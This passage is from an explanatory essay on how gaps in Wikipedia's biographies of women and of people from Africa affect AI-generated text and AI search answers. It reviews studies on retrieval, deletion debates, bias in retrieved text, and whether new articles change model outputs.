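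Better retrieval raised scores for all three groups, but it widened the gap between them because it helped more where there was more evidence to find. Replacing a simpler system that read the first 1,000 words of the search results with the full system raised the score from 19.0 to 21.8 for the general sample, from 17.4 to 19.3 for women, and only from 16.4 to 17.3 for women in Africa.

In a human check of 100 sections, 68% of the generated information was absent from the real article, and the annotators could confirm only 17% of these additions from the web pages. Under their strict standard, a sentence failed if it had one unsupported detail. Fan and Gardent advised against using text generators on Wikipedia. Their system is far weaker than current models, but a stronger model still can't cite newspaper interviews that were never published.

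### Deletion debates and AI search

Wikipedia's editors also debate and decide which biographies to remove. *From Wikipedia to AI Answers*, a study presented in 2026 at Wikimania, the annual conference of Wikipedia's community, examined 2,317 biographies nominated for deletion on English Wikipedia in the first three months of 2025. Editors kept women's biographies more often than men's, and the women's had better references. The researchers suggest that women's biographies need stronger evidence to be kept.

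The same result could arise if editors judged everyone alike. Suppose that editors keep 20% of poorly referenced biographies and 70% of well-referenced ones, whatever the subject's gender. In this invented example, women's biographies simply have better references:

| | Men | Women, same standard | Women, higher standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well referenced | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Kept if poorly referenced | 20% | 20% | 10% |
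| Kept if well referenced | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Kept overall | 35% | 50% | 40% |

Editors keep more women's biographies in both cases, so the overall rates can't show whether editors hold women to a higher standard. A fair comparison would match women and men whose articles have equally good references.

It would also have to allow for who gets nominated. If editors are quicker to challenge women's biographies, including sound ones, the women's biographies in these debates will have better references than the men's. The bias would then be in the nominations rather than the verdicts. A less troubling possible explanation for better references is that groups such as Women in Red take more care over them because they expect challenges.

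The researchers then compared the debates with answers from Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar, two AI systems that search the web. They rated references using Wikipedia's own list of reliable and unreliable sources. The AI systems' references were less reliable overall than Wikipedia's, and less reliable for women than for men. The researchers see this as a sign that gaps in Wikipedia can carry over into AI answers. But on Wikipedia, women had better references than men, so the systems can't simply have copied Wikipedia's references. A shortage of good coverage elsewhere on the web seems at least as likely a cause. The abstract doesn't give the size of these differences.

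### How a search can add bias

Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in the first of three papers called *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked models for lists of physics experts. The lists reflected the field's male majority, included too few Asian scientists and too many White ones, and favoured highly cited people. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) examined who wrote the papers that three models recommended and found no significant difference from the real distribution by gender, race or country. Search can also change whom a model recommends.

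In the second paper of the series, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) found that nothing they tried improved both the accuracy and the balance of the models' lists of physicists. When they gave two Gemini models access to web search, the share of real physicists stayed high or rose slightly, but the lists became less diverse by gender and ethnicity. Asking for a balanced list made it more diverse, but also led to more names that the researchers couldn't match to a real physicist.

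Retrieved text can also introduce stereotypes. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, gave 16 models questions such as who the secretary was when a man and a woman arrived late for a board meeting. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown". If a model gives $n_s$ stereotyped answers and $n_c$ answers that reverse the stereotype to *n* such questions, its bias score is

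$$B = 100 \times \frac{n_s - n_c}{n}$$

Before answering, the models received ten sentences that contained either stereotypes or their opposites. The stereotyped sentences raised the gender score of all 16 models, for example from 5 to 15 for GPT-3.5 and from about 0 to 12 for the largest post-trained version of Qwen. The reversed stereotypes lowered it for 13 of them. The effect was much weaker when the question contained enough information to answer it.

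The sentences were blunt, such as "women don't know how to drive", and Wikipedia articles rarely contain anything like them. The experiment shows that retrieved text can bias a model that seemed neutral, but it doesn't show that Wikipedia's text does so in practice.

### Whether more articles would improve the answers

Liu and colleagues' results for 53 physicists suggest that a new article can make someone known to a model. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, add evidence from a different subject, using 125 Wikipedia edits by animal welfare campaigners, a group to which one of the three researchers belongs. After a small Llama model was trained on the edits, its perplexity on animal welfare text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, fell from 11.9 to 8.4. Training on other Wikipedia passages left the perplexity almost unchanged.

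The result is weaker than it sounds. According to the abstract, the test text was held out, but the methods section describes testing on the same passages used in training. The edits also made up all of the extra training text, whereas in a real corpus they would be a tiny fraction. The researchers did not test a chatbot's answers either. A more useful finding for biographers is that edits with specific commitments, names and dates had the most influence, while brief statements of opinion had little.

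An article may not be enough, as GPT-4's six missing women show, and its language may matter. In *Same question, different history* (2026), Guey, Zhang and colleagues asked 11 models who had invented things that several countries claim. The models named the Russian radio pioneer Alexander Popov in 85% of answers to Russian questions but in only about half of answers in other languages. They named Bell and Newton almost every time in any language. The study didn't test the effect of articles, but it suggests that a biography in Italian might do little to help a model name its subject when asked in English.

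AI could now write the missing articles much faster than volunteers. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that AI-assisted additions through a project called WikiVault initially made existing Korean Wikipedia articles about nine times as long as comparable ones. Four weeks later, they were still 2.6 times as long. But *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) warns that text reworked by language models may work less well for retrieval than the original. Machine-written biographies based on scarce sources could also fill Wikipedia with the kind of unsupported detail Fan and Gardent found, which later models would then learn as fact.

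The best test would start with a few hundred women who qualify for a Wikipedia article but have none. Volunteers would write articles on a randomly chosen half, and researchers would ask several models about all the women before and after the articles were published. Models with web search could show a difference within weeks. Researchers would have to wait for models trained on the new articles before they could test answers from memory.
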